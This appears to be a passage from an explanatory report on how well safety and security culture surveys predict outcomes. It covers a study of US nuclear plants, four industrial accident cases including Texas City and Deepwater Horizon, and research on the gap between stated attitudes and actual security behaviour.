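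The results may differ because the analyses combined different kinds of data. Clarke mixed individual and group scores and had only six studies that measured accidents after the survey, while Jiang and colleagues used only individual scores. Beus and colleagues' results for teams and organisations are the most comparable to a site score, and they suggest that safety culture and accidents influence each other.

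It therefore helps to check what happened shortly before a survey. A score that drops after an accident may add little to the accident report. If the hazard remains and causes another accident, the low score will appear to have predicted it, but so will the first accident. A low score is more useful at a site with a clean record, because it adds information that the record does not contain.

### The study of US nuclear plants

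The study by Morrow and colleagues is an unusually thorough test in a high-consequence industry. Two of its authors worked for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which regulates US nuclear plants, and the third worked for the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), the industry's own organisation. Together they had access to performance records for almost every operating plant in the country.

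About 100 randomly chosen people at each site, including long-term contractors, received an email with a link to the survey. Of the 6,333 people invited, 48% responded, and 2,876 gave usable answers. These came from 63 sites, or 97% of the total. About 16% of respondents worked in operations, 17% in maintenance and 10% in security.

The researchers then compared each site's average with 11 performance measures, for 2010 (the survey year) and for 2011. Because the outcomes came from the regulator and INPO rather than from the questionnaire, common-method bias is much less of a concern than in most of the studies in the meta-analyses. These are the correlations for the overall score:

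| Measure | What it covers | 2010 | 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unplanned scrams | Unplanned immediate reactor shutdowns, adjusted for operating hours | -0.37 | -0.27 |
| Allegations | Concerns that site personnel took to the NRC | -0.21 | -0.36 |
| Cross-cutting findings, total | Inspection findings that inspectors traced to a wider weakness at the site | -0.39 | -0.20 |
| Cross-cutting findings, human performance | The part of the total that concerns how people did their work | -0.28 | -0.12 |
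| Cross-cutting findings, problem resolution | The part that concerns how the site finds and fixes problems | -0.37 | -0.27 |
| Substantive cross-cutting issues | Themes in the findings where the NRC had concerns about the site's response | -0.23 | -0.26 |
| Oversight level | How closely the NRC supervised the site, from 1 to 5 | -0.23 | -0.30 |
| Chemistry index | Impurities and corrosion products in plant systems | -0.27 | -0.45 |
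| Human error rate | Negative events that resulted from human error | -0.36 | -0.22 |
| Forced loss rate | Power production lost to unplanned events | -0.11 | -0.31 |
| Industrial accident rate | Deaths, and accidents that led to lost or restricted work days | 0.01 | -0.25 |

All but one of the 22 correlations are negative, as the theory predicts. With 63 sites, a correlation is statistically significant if it is stronger than about -0.25, meaning that chance alone would produce one at least that far from zero less than 5% of the time. Six of the 2010 correlations and seven of the 2011 correlations are significant.

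Morrow and colleagues conclude that the relation was stronger and more consistent in 2010, the survey year, than in 2011. Their table doesn't show this for the overall score, which had an average correlation of -0.26 in 2010 and -0.27 in 2011. The 2011 figure is encouraging for prediction, because that is the only year in which every outcome came after the survey.

In 2010 the overall score had no significant correlation with allegations, substantive cross-cutting issues, oversight level, forced losses or industrial accidents. In 2011 it had none with the total number of cross-cutting findings, the human performance findings, the human error rate or industrial accidents. These lists deserve little weight, because in 2011 industrial accidents missed the significance threshold at -0.25 while substantive cross-cutting issues passed it at -0.26. A correlation of -0.27 among 63 sites is compatible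 with a true value from about -0.02 to -0.49, so the study can't show that culture scores predict shutdowns but fail to predict human error.

The number of tests is another reason for caution. Morrow and colleagues divided the questionnaire into nine factors, such as training quality and willingness to raise concerns, and tested each factor and the overall score. Ten scores, 11 measures and two years make 220 correlations. If culture had no relation to performance, about 11 would probably still look significant. The table marks nearly 100 as significant, far more than chance would normally produce. However, the factors overlap heavily (management commitment correlates at 0.98 with the overall score), so these results repeat one another.

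A strict correction for the 22 tests of the overall score would require a correlation stronger than about -0.38. Only two correlations pass, those with the total number of cross-cutting findings in 2010 (-0.39) and the chemistry index in 2011 (-0.45). The general pattern is therefore more trustworthy than any single figure, and it would be misleading to quote the -0.45 alone as the predictive power of a culture survey.

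Some of the measures also have a built-in connection with culture. Inspectors attach a cross-cutting label to a finding when they think a broader problem, such as poor control of work, contributed most to it. The NRC considers these labels conceptually related to safety culture. A correlation between the survey and the labelled findings may therefore partly show that staff and inspectors agree about the culture, rather than that the survey predicts failures. The chemistry index avoids this problem because it compares measured impurities with set limits.

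Allegations are harder to interpret. Staff may go to the regulator because they have lost confidence in their managers, which would explain why sites with poor scores had more allegations in 2011. But as with other reported incidents, the count also depends on how willing people are to complain. One site had 66 allegations in 2010, when the average was six, and such an outlier can strongly affect a correlation.

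The researchers also tested all nine factors together. After the usual adjustment for chance, the factors accounted for 39% of the variance in allegations in 2011, 15% of the variance in the chemistry index and no more than 11% for any other 2011 measure. The unadjusted figures were 48% for allegations and 27% for chemistry, but these are inflated, because nine sets of random numbers would account for about 15% of the variance among 63 sites.

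Of the nine factors, personal responsibility was the weakest predictor. Its statements were about the respondent's own duty, such as "It is my responsibility to raise nuclear safety concerns". The average rating was 6.54 out of 7, so scores differed little between sites. Questioning attitude was a better predictor, with a correlation with allegations of -0.41 in 2010 and -0.48 in 2011. One of its statements was about whether personnel promptly identify and report conditions that can affect safety. This supports asking people about what happens around them rather than about their own principles.

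None of these analyses tested whether the survey adds predictive information to the previous year's record. For findings about problem resolution, the correlations with survey scores were -0.37 in 2010 and -0.27 in 2011. If sites' findings in the two years had a correlation of 0.6 with each other, the survey would add almost nothing to a 2011 forecast based on the 2010 findings. Its separate contribution would be about -0.06 on the same scale. If findings varied more from year to year, the survey would add more. A regulator with both sets of records could easily check this, and should do so before paying for a survey as a forecasting tool.

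No measure was specific to security. Allegations to the NRC can concern security, but the study's count also includes complaints about maintenance, radiation protection, harassment and other matters. Security staff contributed to the scores, but the results don't show whether sites with better scores had fewer access violations or did better in tests of their guards.

Taken at face value, a correlation of -0.27 means that survey scores help slightly in comparing sites. If scores and outcomes both followed a bell curve, the site with the better score would have the better record in about 59 of every 100 pairs, compared with 50 by chance. The scores could help an inspector choose between two sites when nothing else separates them, but a good score is a poor reason to cancel an inspection.

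### How long a score stays predictive

Injuries are rare, so a team may need a follow-up period of a year or more to record enough of them to show the team's real level of risk. But a longer period also gives the climate more time to change.

Survey scores seem to predict injuries better over shorter periods. Beus and colleagues compared 11 samples in which researchers counted injuries after the survey, over nine months on average. The correlation between scores and injuries was weaker in samples with longer periods, and the length of the period accounted for 39% of the variation in the results. With so few samples, this is only a rough indication. They found no such effect for injuries that came before the survey, perhaps because workers remember a serious injury for years.

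Results vary between studies. Zohar (2000) found that a work group's safety climate at one manufacturer predicted minor injuries requiring medical attention over the next five months. Mearns and colleagues (2003) studied 13 offshore oil and gas installations and found stronger correlations in the first year than in the second, although none of the correlations with accident rates was statistically significant. In the chemical industry, Bergman and colleagues (2014) found that scores stopped predicting the most severe incidents after three months.

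The nuclear results seem to show the opposite. The 2011 records began almost five months after the survey closed and continued for a year, yet the average correlation was no weaker than in 2010. Nuclear plants may change more slowly than factories or construction sites, and several of the measures reflect problems that take time to build up. Morrow and colleagues suggest that low scores may be an early sign of trouble that leads to closer supervision only later, if the site doesn't deal with it.

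Survey results therefore probably do not all remain valid for the same length of time. If an organisation surveys staff every two years, the result may no longer apply in the second year, especially after a reorganisation or a change of leadership. The organisation can check this by calculating the correlation between scores and incidents separately for each three-month period after the survey, if it has enough sites and incidents.

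### Dangerous work and severe accidents

Comparisons across industries can make a score look more predictive than it is. Suppose two offices score 5.7 and 5.9 and each have one injury per 100 workers, while two foundries score 4.9 and 5.1 and each have six. The correlation across the four workplaces is -0.97, but it reflects only the difference between offices and foundries, which is known without a survey. Within each industry, the higher-scoring workplace is no safer than the other.

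Smith and colleagues (2006), whose study is on Christian and colleagues' list, found this problem when they compared employees' ratings of climate with injury records at 33 companies. The relation disappeared once they adjusted for how hazardous each company's industry was. With 33 companies, they could have missed a weak relation that remained after the adjustment. Even so, the result is a good reason to distrust any correlation calculated across both safe and dangerous kinds of work.

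The wording of questionnaires can make this worse. Beus and colleagues found that many climate surveys include statements about how dangerous the job is, although danger can come from the work itself rather than from the employer's priorities. At the level of teams and organisations, ratings of job risk correlated at -0.47 with past injuries, compared with -0.29 for climate as a whole, though the job-risk figure comes from only three small samples. Surveys with more off-topic content, including statements about job risk, also tended to correlate more strongly with past injuries.

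This difficulty mostly doesn't arise in the nuclear study, because all its sites are in the same industry and under the same regulator. It may arise when a company compares its own teams, for example if some handle dangerous chemicals and others work at desks. Those groups need separate comparisons or an adjustment for exposure.

Severe accidents are also harder to study than minor ones. In the samples that Beus and colleagues analysed, the correlation between climate and later injuries was -0.26 when researchers included minor injuries, but only -0.08 when they counted just the more serious ones that US rules require employers to record. The second figure comes from two samples with 50 teams or sites in total, so the difference may be due to chance, though it fits the finding that predictions in the chemical industry held only for a short time.

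Nuclear accidents are so rare that Morrow and colleagues had to use less serious events that may indicate declining performance. Their results give some reason to expect that plants with better scores will, on average, have fewer of these events in the following year. Whether those plants are also less likely to have a catastrophe depends on how similar the causes of small and large failures are, which this research did not test. It also did not test whether scores can predict theft, sabotage or other deliberate acts.

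## Serious failures that followed a culture assessment

Correlations across many sites show how scores and accidents are related on average, but not what a particular assessment got right or missed. Four cases allow a closer look because staff answered questions about safety culture before something went badly wrong, and investigators later described the same workplace in detail. All four were safety failures, though the 2012 break-in at Y-12, a US nuclear weapons plant, raises similar questions about security.

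| Workplace | Assessment | What followed | General verdict of the assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snorre Alpha, a Norwegian oil and gas platform | Questionnaire, 2003 | Gas blowout, 28 November 2004 | Favourable in areas that investigators later criticised |
| A Dutch air force helicopter squadron | Questionnaire, September 2013 | Rotor strike, October 2013 | Mostly mature |
| BP's Texas City refinery | Questionnaire and interviews, late 2004 | Explosion, 23 March 2005 | Severely critical |
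| The Deepwater Horizon drilling rig | Interviews and focus groups, March 2010 | Blowout and explosion, 20 April 2010 | "Relatively strong" |

### Snorre Alpha

In November 2004 Statoil (now Equinor) was preparing to reuse part of an old well at Snorre Alpha. As the crew pulled tubing out, it acted like a piston and sucked gas up the well, according to the industrial-history site Equinor Industriminne. The gas escaped through a worn section of casing into the surrounding rock and came out at the seabed, according to a company statement (Equinor, 2005). Nobody was hurt and the gas did not ignite. TerraDaily reports that Norway's Petroleum Safety Authority still called it one of the most serious incidents ever on the Norwegian shelf, and that Statoil faced a penalty of about 10 million euros.

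Staff at Snorre A had completed a safety culture survey, with answers on a five-point scale, the year before the blowout. In 2009 the safety researcher Stian Antonsen compared the survey results with two investigations of the blowout. Boskeljon-Horst, Sillem and Dekker (2022), in *'Ladder'-based safety culture assessments inversely predict safety outcomes*, report that he found an inverse relationship, with the survey giving a good impression where the investigators found weaknesses. In its own inquiry, Statoil blamed poor planning, a poor grasp of the risk and a failure to follow the company's governing documents, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Human error cited for Snorre A gas leak*. A longer causal analysis found weaknesses in organisation, management, systems and work processes, according to the company's own account, *Snorre A blowout causes analysed* (Equinor, 2005).

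The survey may have been wrong or out of date. The blowout happened between 11 and 23 months after the survey, and in some of the safety studies in the previous section, scores lost their predictive value within months.

The assessment may also have detected a real strength. Wackers and Coeckelbergh (2008), in *Vulnerability and imagination in the Snorre A gas blowout and recovery*, argue that a culture of optimising business performance created the conditions for the blowout, but that the crew's imagination prevented a disaster. If so, the platform was bad at planning this job but good at dealing with the emergency, and a single culture score can't capture both.

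### The Dutch helicopter squadron

Boskeljon-Horst and colleagues wanted to know whether a more detailed questionnaire would do better than a five-point scale. Their questionnaire had 28 questions. For each, respondents read five descriptions of working life, in random order, and chose the one closest to their own squadron. Each description stood for a level on a "ladder" of maturity, from worst to best: pathological, reactive, calculative (reliant on rules and systems), proactive and generative.

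Of the squadron's 76 pilots and crew members, 31 replied. A few weeks later, one of the squadron's crews was parking a helicopter after a training mission. The marshaller, who was directing them from the ground, chose a space that the crew thought was too small, so they decided to park on the other side of another helicopter. The marshaller left in irritation, and the crew carried on without him. The co-pilot saw a light post but judged it far enough away and did not mention it, and the rotor blades hit it.

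An official committee investigated. The researchers, who were not members of the committee, matched its findings to seven topics in their survey and gave each finding a level on the ladder:

| Topic | Most common answer to one of the survey questions | How the researchers rated the accident findings |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking rules | Crews can recognise when to doubt a rule (63%) | All 6 calculative |
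| Empowerment | Every employee can judge safety and act on it (87%) | 8 generative, 1 proactive |
| Mission and safety | Safety is part of every aspect of my job (52%) | 2 calculative, 1 reactive |
| Openness | Leaders and colleagues encourage me to report unsafe conditions (46%) | 1 proactive, 1 calculative, 1 pathological |
| Personal limits | Watching each other for stress and fatigue is part of the job (73%) | 9 pathological, 2 generative |
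| Learning lessons | Nothing changes after a safety report (39%) | 1 reactive |
| Causes of accidents | Accidents can't be prevented, so the organisation stays wary (65%) | 2 calculative, 1 reactive |

The survey answers and this crew's behaviour differed most clearly on personal limits. Most respondents described crews that watch for stress and make allowances for it, but this crew was irritated and distracted and did nothing about it.

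The survey was accurate about empowerment, however. Respondents described people who make their own safety decisions, and the crew did so when it rejected the parking space. Boskeljon-Horst and colleagues still count this as evidence of inverse prediction, because the committee blamed the accident partly on decisions that the crew was free to make. It would be more accurate to fault the ladder's assumption that more freedom is always safer. A high level on a maturity survey can accurately describe behaviour that is dangerous in certain situations.

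Two of the survey's results were also warning signs. The most common answer about safety reports was that they change nothing, and 32% said that rules gave way in practice when there was an operational advantage. A summary that called the squadron "mostly mature" would have left out both results. The committee also noted that another helicopter had hit a container while taxiing three years earlier. Managers had only weeks to respond to the survey, and the researchers report no significant changes in the squadron between the survey and the accident.

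Some of the ratings are hard to accept. Only two of the six findings on breaking rules describe what the crew did; the other four state what the regulations require. One finding that the researchers placed at the pathological level includes the remark that human attention span is limited, which is true in any culture. The findings also cover one crew over a few minutes, whereas the survey covered a whole squadron. If one crew in ten worked this way, the majority's survey answers could be accurate and the accident could still happen.

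### BP's Texas City refinery

In late 2004 the head of the Texas City refinery asked for the "brutal facts" about its safety culture. The consultancy Telos Group surveyed 1,080 employees, interviewed 112 people and delivered an alarming report in January 2005. Two months later an explosion at the refinery killed 15 people.

The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *BP Texas City Final Investigation Report* (2007) quotes the consultants' findings rather than an overall score. Staff told the consultants the refinery rewarded production and staying within budget above all else. Dangerous conditions persisted after people pointed them out, because "the unit cannot come down now". The consultants found an "exceptional degree of fear of catastrophic incidents" and told managers they had never seen such intense worry among the people "closest to the valve". Senior contractors also pointed out hazards they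 said other plants in the area did not have.

The refinery's leaders accepted the findings, and its head wrote that the evidence was strong and that he accepted responsibility. In February they presented the main points to two of BP's refining executives. BP had already ordered a 25% cut in the refinery's budget for 2005, and the refinery's head had negotiated back less than half of the cut. His team now asked for another $41 million, but for the 2006 budget.

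On 17 March, six days before the explosion, he summarised the Telos report for the refinery's supervisors and added that safety performance in 2005 "may be the best ever". He was relying on improved personal injury rates. BP's executives had considered intervening further at Texas City but decided against it for the same reason.

Injury rates mostly reflect falls, cuts and similar accidents. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board stresses that they are a poor guide to process safety, the control of flammable and toxic materials. Leaks and other losses of containment had risen from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004, and at the end of 2004 the refinery had completed only a third of the actions required after process safety incidents. A culture score could likewise predict injuries fairly well but not explosions.

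Two months was too short to renew an ageing refinery, but some of the conditions that made the explosion so deadly could have been corrected without major investment. Managers had allowed occupied trailers close to the unit. They started the unit up with faulty instruments, without the required safety review and without moving non-essential staff away. The Telos report did not predict those particular failures, but it described a refinery where people ticked off safety checks without controlling the risk. The investigators found that someone had ticked off the trailer assessment without properly analysing the hazard.

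It is less clear how much the survey added to what managers already knew. Three people had died at the refinery in 2004, and a business plan dated 15 March 2005 contained a warning that the site would probably "kill someone in the next 12-18 months". The survey may have been most useful for explaining why the problems persisted, since the leak figures could not show that staff had stopped expecting anyone to fix the problems.

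### Deepwater Horizon

The assessment of the Deepwater Horizon produced both reassuring findings and warnings. Transocean, which owned the rig and operated it for BP, commissioned a review of its safety culture after a series of fatal accidents. Two Lloyd's Register inspectors visited the rig from 12 to 16 March 2010 and spoke to at least 40 Transocean workers, according to the law firm Parker Waichman, which cites the New York Times. Five weeks later the well blew out, and the explosions and fire killed 11 people.

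The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Drilling Rig Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2016) quotes the reviewers' judgement that the rig was "relatively strong in many of the core aspects of safety management". Almost everyone felt able to raise safety concerns and expected action on those the rig's own managers could deal with, but workers felt they had little influence at divisional or corporate level.

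Other answers from workers on the Deepwater Horizon were more worrying. Energy Voice, also citing the New York Times, reports that about 54% feared reprisals for reporting problems. One worker told the reviewers that the crew could "only work around so much", and extracts published by the Society of Environmental Journalists include complaints that drilling took priority over planned maintenance and that the nine-year-old rig had never been in dry dock.

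Almost everyone felt able to raise concerns, yet more than half feared reprisals. Workers may have been thinking of different kinds of report. Pointing out a broken handrail is safer than admitting a mistake, and the extracts specifically mention mistakes. The Norwegian railway interviews described earlier showed the same pattern. Journalists could therefore use the assessment to support either view. Government Executive's *Fear Kills* (2010) presented it as an example of a culture that discourages honest discussion, but also quoted the finding that almost everyone felt able to speak up.

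The complaints about equipment closely match what investigators found. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Report of Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Explosion, Fire, Sinking* lists poorly maintained electrical equipment that may have ignited the gas. An audit in April 2010 had found some of this equipment "severely corroded". The rig's chief electronics technician told investigators that it was standard practice to silence certain gas alarms so that false alarms did not wake people. The Coast Guard concluded that Transocean had failed to instil a culture that ensures safety.

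Some of the crew's confidence was poorly founded. Workers viewed the company's method for planning risky tasks favourably, but the U.S. Chemical Safety Board found that Transocean had not properly applied its planning and risk management processes at this well. The crew also judged safety by the number of injuries that led to time off work, much as BP's managers had done at Texas City.

Transocean's summary of the review for its North American division is dated 2 July 2010, ten weeks after the explosion, so managers could not have used it to prevent the accident. They did have an earlier warning from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, which inspected four of Transocean's North Sea rigs in 2009. It found good training and communication, but also a culture of "discipline, blame and zero tolerance", according to SHP's *Blame culture prominent on Transocean rigs*. Time's *Quotes of the Day*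 (2010) reports that Transocean heard this about two months before the explosion. The inspections covered other rigs, so the finding was about the company rather than the Deepwater Horizon.

### What can be inferred from these accidents

These cases show that a good overall assessment does not rule out serious weaknesses. The Deepwater Horizon is the best evidence, because corroded equipment and silenced alarms are physical conditions that someone could have checked in March 2010. The Dutch and Snorre Alpha cases are weaker evidence. The Dutch case depends on how the researchers rated the committee's findings, and the weaknesses at Snorre Alpha might have developed after the survey.

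The cases can't show how often a good score is misleading, because they all come from workplaces where an accident happened. Suppose 900 of 1,000 sites have good scores and 100 have poor ones, and in the following year 1% of those with good scores and 3% of those with poor scores have a serious accident. Nine of the twelve accidents would follow a good score, even though a poor score meant three times the risk. Most sites in real surveys seem to score well, so most accidents will probably follow good scores whether or not the scores are useful.

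Staff at many workplaces complain about maintenance and blame without a disaster following, though such complaints look like predictions after an explosion. On the Deepwater Horizon, 54% feared reprisals. Energy Voice puts the figure at 43% across the four Transocean rigs in the review, which implies an average of about 39% for the other three if each rig had the same number of respondents. Only 40 or so people were interviewed on the Deepwater Horizon, so its figure has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points and the rig may not have been unusual. A 2004 survey similarly found that in all of BP's business units, mistakes might be held against people. The Telos findings are more persuasive because the consultants could compare Texas City with their other clients and thought it was exceptional.

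A manager can act on a complaint without knowing whether it predicts disaster. An inspector can check the complaint that "drilling takes priority over maintenance" against the maintenance records within days. If the other three rigs had the same problem, it would have been worth fixing there too.

Hindsight affects the accident investigation, the other half of the comparison, because investigators already know that something went wrong and look for the reasons. The Dutch committee criticised non-standard radio calls and poor attention to the rotor blades, but it also noted that taxiing on the same platform had been safe and uneventful the week before. Nobody examined those earlier movements as closely. They might have contained the same lapses, in which case the lapses were normal for the squadron and do little to explain why this helicopter hit a post. Boskeljon-Horst and colleagues tried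 to limit hindsight bias by using every finding in the committee's report, which stopped them from choosing convenient ones but couldn't remove any bias in the report itself.

Investigators also often cite culture when explaining failures. Antonsen, Nilsen and Almklov (2017), in *Regulating the Intangible*, list a train derailment, the Fukushima nuclear accident and the 2011 terrorist attacks in Oslo as disasters where investigators highlighted it. *Culture as a tool and stumbling block for learning* (2015) warns that naming culture as the explanation may end the search for causes too early. If "poor culture" is partly a label for whatever people did before an accident, a favourable earlier survey will nearly always seem to have been wrong.

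Assessors who know about a disaster do not always judge the organisation's safety culture harshly. In 2011, during the lawsuits over the Deepwater Horizon disaster, an expert commissioned by BP concluded that the company had created "a well elaborated safety culture". The U.S. Chemical Safety Board objected that this assessment did not test whether BP had followed its own risk policies at the well. Who pays for an assessment, and whether the assessor checks practice as well as policy, may affect the verdict as much as hindsight does.

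The title of the Dutch paper makes a much stronger claim than the paper's evidence supports. An inverse relationship would mean that squadrons with higher scores have more accidents, and that a regulator should worry most about the best-scoring ones. The paper covers only one squadron with one accident, which isn't enough to show this. Antonsen's study adds a second case, but researchers chose both cases because an accident had followed a survey. At the 63 US nuclear sites in the previous section, by contrast, better scores generally went with slightly better safety records.

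Testing the inverse claim would require giving many squadrons the same questionnaire and counting later accidents per flying hour in all of them, including those that had none. The accident findings would also need a rater who did not know the survey results. Boskeljon-Horst and colleagues suggest that the two methods may be impossible to compare, because the survey is about how people create safety and the investigation is about how it failed.

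## The gap between what people say and what they do

Culture scores are built from individuals' answers, which can be a poor guide to what those people do. Psychologists have studied this gap since the 1930s. Security researchers later compared questionnaire answers with logs and live tests, often among ordinary computer users rather than staff at high-consequence sites. The evidence in this section comes from general psychology and security, except for one safety study in a packaging plant.

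### Attitudes, intentions and behaviour

For a study published in 1934, the sociologist Richard LaPiere travelled across the United States with a young Chinese couple and recorded whether hotels and restaurants served them. Almost all did. He then wrote to each establishment to ask whether it would accept Chinese guests, and almost all the replies were negative. *The Influence of Attitudes on Behavior* (Ajzen, Fishbein and colleagues, 2021) mentions a later objection that whoever answered the letter may not have been the person who had served the couple.

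A 1937 study by Corey avoided that problem and is closer to security, because it was about breaking rules when nobody seemed to be checking. Corey asked college students about their attitudes to cheating, then gave them several chances to cheat by letting them score their own tests. Their attitudes were almost uncorrelated with their cheating. By the late 1960s, at least 45 studies had compared stated attitudes with observed behaviour. Wicker reviewed them in 1969 and found that the correlations were often near zero and rarely above 0.30, a level that explains 9% of the variance.

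People may say one thing and do another partly because they give the answers they think others want, but that can't be the whole explanation. Psychologists tried to avoid such answers by using questionnaires that hid their purpose and by measuring physical signs such as sweating palms. According to Ajzen and colleagues, few researchers checked whether these methods predicted behaviour any better, and those who did found that plain questions predicted it better than disguised ones.

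Ajzen and Fishbein (1977), in *Attitude-Behavior Relations*, looked instead at whether the question matched the behaviour. They described attitudes and acts by four elements (target, action, context and time) and found strong relations only when at least the target and the action matched. Here is how two invented survey statements compare:

| Element | "I care about security" | "I will lock my screen whenever I leave my desk this month" |
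|---|---|---|
| Target | Security in general | My screen |
| Action | None | Locking it |
| Context | None | Leaving my desk |
| Time | None | This month |

Many statements in culture surveys are closer to the first example. They can still be informative, because a general attitude is better at predicting a pattern of behaviour than a single act. Suppose an attitude to security has a correlation of 0.15 with each of ten habits, such as locking screens and challenging strangers, and the habits have correlations of 0.20 with one another. The attitude's correlation with the total across all ten is then:

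10 × 0.15 / √(10 + 90 × 0.20) = 0.28

Ten habits form 90 ordered pairs. The correlation nearly doubles because the chance effects of each situation partly cancel out. A general security score is therefore more likely to predict a count of many kinds of lapse than a count of borrowed badges alone. It is least likely to predict one rare act by one person, such as copying a confidential file.

Intentions are more closely related to behaviour than attitudes are. In Sheeran's 2002 meta-analysis of 422 studies with 82,107 participants, intentions accounted for an average of 28% of the variance in behaviour, a correlation of 0.53. If both measures followed a bell curve, then in about 68 of every 100 pairs of people, the person with the stronger intention would also do more of the behaviour. Participants in many such studies report their own behaviour, so the correlation is probably lower for behaviour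 that somebody else records. The figure also comes from questions about intentions to do particular things, which few culture surveys include.

Webb and Sheeran (2006), in *Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?*, combined 47 experiments that randomly assigned some participants to a treatment that strengthened their intentions. On average, the treatments raised intentions by 0.66 standard deviations but changed behaviour by only 0.36. If scores follow a bell curve, the average treated participant had a stronger intention than 75% of the untreated group but outdid only 64% of it in behaviour.

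*The Intention-Behavior Gap* concludes that a measure can predict behaviour well even when changing that measure has little effect on behaviour. If an awareness campaign raises survey scores, a security lead should expect conduct to improve less than the scores, and should measure conduct separately.

### Security answers compared with logs and tests

The most direct security test is to compare what people say they do with what they do on their computers. Wash, Rader and Fennell did this with 122 people over six weeks in *Can People Self-Report Security Accurately?* (2017). Relatively few behaviours correlated with people's own accounts of them, and most of those that did involved a specific action that people take regularly. Participants could not accurately report several important behaviours. The researchers point out that security is almost never a computer user's main goal, so much of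 it goes unnoticed.

With 122 people, a correlation weaker than about 0.18 would be hard to distinguish from zero, so some of the apparent failures may be weak correlations. But a correlation that weak would explain only about 3% of the variance in what people did.

In *Asking for a Friend*, Redmiles, Zhu and colleagues (2018) had far more data on a single behaviour, installing software updates. They took records of 517,932 updates on home computers, found 11 of the messages that had prompted people to install them, and showed one to each of 2,092 survey respondents. Some respondents said how soon they would install the update, and others said how soon they would advise a friend to.

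| | Survey answers | Computer records |
|---|---|---|
| Median time to update | Within a week | Within a few weeks |
| Median advice to a friend | Immediately | Not applicable |
| Usually updating faster | Multiplies the odds of a faster update by 5.85 | Multiplies them by 1.55 |
| Message mentions a restart | No detectable effect | Roughly halves the odds of a faster update |
| Message mentions only security | No detectable effect | More than triples the odds |

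The respondents knew what they ought to do, since they gave friends stricter advice than they expected to follow themselves. They also overstated how consistent they were. People who generally install updates quickly do install a given update sooner, but this relationship was much stronger in the survey than in the records.

The survey respondents did not own the computers, so the study, unlike the one by Wash and colleagues, can't show how far any one person's answer was from that person's conduct. The updates also dated from 2009 to 2012, whereas the survey was in 2018. Redmiles and colleagues found no consistent trend in update speeds over the years they could check, so the delay is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

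Surveys do better when each group of questions has a matching behaviour. The Security Behavior Intentions Scale (SeBIS) has 16 statements in four groups. Egelman, Harbach and Peer (2016), in *Behavior Ever Follows Intention?*, ran three experiments and found that each group's score was correlated with its own test:

| Group of statements | Behaviour it was correlated with |
|---|---|
| Awareness | Correctly identifying a phishing website |
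| Passwords | Creating passwords that resisted quick cracking |
| Updating | Applying software updates |
| Securing devices | Using a lock screen on a smartphone |

Ajzen and Fishbein would predict this pattern. The correlations are useful evidence that the answers mean something, but they don't make SeBIS an accurate predictor of an individual's behaviour. Sawaya, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A High Coverage Cybersecurity Scale Predictive of User Behavior*, call the relation "far from being perfect". They also cite a study by Sharif and colleagues in which SeBIS answers helped predict who would visit malicious websites, but about 20% less accurately than people's recorded behaviour did.

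The HAIS-Q, a questionnaire designed for employees, has passed a similar test. It covers knowledge, attitudes and self-reported behaviour in areas such as email, passwords and incident reporting. *The Human Aspects of Information Security Questionnaire (HAIS-Q)* (Parsons and colleagues, 2017) reports a study of 112 university students who completed the questionnaire and took part in a laboratory phishing experiment. Students with higher scores performed better in the experiment. This is stronger evidence than a second questionnaire would provide, because the researchers observed how the students handled the emails. But students in a laboratory have time to look at each message and no pressure from other work.

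Many of the more impressive results for security questionnaires come from comparing one set of answers with another. In *A Self-Report Measure of End-User Security Attitudes (SA-6)*, Faklaris, Dabbish and Hong report that their six-statement attitude scale is significantly associated with people's intentions and recent secure behaviour, both reported by the same people. Sawaya and colleagues list two later studies in which the scale failed to predict whether people adopted a password tool or whether they would opt out of online tracking, respectively.

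*The Employee Cybersecurity Awareness Framework* (2025) reports regression models in which employees' cybersecurity awareness accounted for 55% of the variance in the outcome at one multinational and 60% in a larger sample from several organisations. The 60% figure corresponds to a correlation of about 0.77, well above Sheeran's average for intentions. If the outcome was measured by more answers from the same employees, common-method bias could account for much of that figure.

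### Why people don't do what they say

Some of the gap comes from people giving the approved answer. The advice to friends in the study by Redmiles and colleagues shows how this can happen without lying, because respondents may report the rule they believe in rather than predict their own behaviour. But the error ran in the other direction in LaPiere's study, where people sounded less welcoming by letter than they were in person. In both studies, answering was easier than acting. A hotel clerk can refuse a hypothetical guest by post without any awkwardness, and a survey respondent can say they would install an update without having to close any files.

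The effort that compliance takes has a large effect on what people do, and a survey can easily overlook it. *Mitigating the Security Intention-Behavior Gap* (Jenkins, Durcikova and Nunamaker, 2021) reports three experiments that measured people's intentions to follow a security policy and then their actual compliance. Intentions predicted behaviour less well when compliance took a lot of effort. Accounting for effort substantially increased the explained variance in compliance.

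The restart result shows the same thing outside the laboratory. A restart takes a few minutes, which was enough to delay real updates, but survey respondents hardly took it into account. Those who said they would put off an update because of the restart or lack of time were no more likely than others to have seen a message that mentioned a restart. Redmiles and colleagues suggest that respondents weren't reading closely, or that a survey can't reproduce an inconvenience people feel in real life.

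Deadlines probably work the same way. An employee may intend to send confidential files through the approved system, and do so every week until the system is slow on the day a report is due. A survey in a quiet month would record the intention accurately. But the lapse depends on how often the approved system gets in the way of urgent work, which the survey didn't cover.

Habit helps to explain why records of past conduct can predict behaviour better than attitudes do. Somebody who has postponed updates for years will usually postpone the next one without thinking about it. In the computer records, people's usual updating speed was related to their speed for each of the four programs that Redmiles and colleagues studied. Behavioural data also predicted better than SeBIS in the study by Sharif and colleagues, which is consistent with habit playing a part. This is a further reason to test any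 survey against a forecast from past records.

Attention matters too, and the largest recent evidence on it comes from a US hospital system. In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho and colleagues (2025) sent ten simulated phishing campaigns to more than 19,500 of its employees over eight months. They randomly assigned employees to receive different kinds of training, or none, after failing a test. They recorded who clicked rather than relying on what employees said they would do.

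Employees who had recently completed the annual security course were no less likely to fail a phishing test. The training shown after a failed test lowered the failure rate by only 1.7 percentage points on average, and most people spent very little time on it. The content of the email mattered far more. About 2% of recipients clicked a link to update their Outlook password, while about 31% clicked one about a supposed change to the holiday policy.

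The trial did not measure attitudes, so it can't show whether employees with better survey answers clicked less. It shows that course completion, which organisations often present as evidence of a good security culture, may have little to do with how employees behave. It also suggests that nearly anyone will click on something. A survey may help identify people who are careless in general, but it can't predict who will be expecting news about their holidays when the email arrives.

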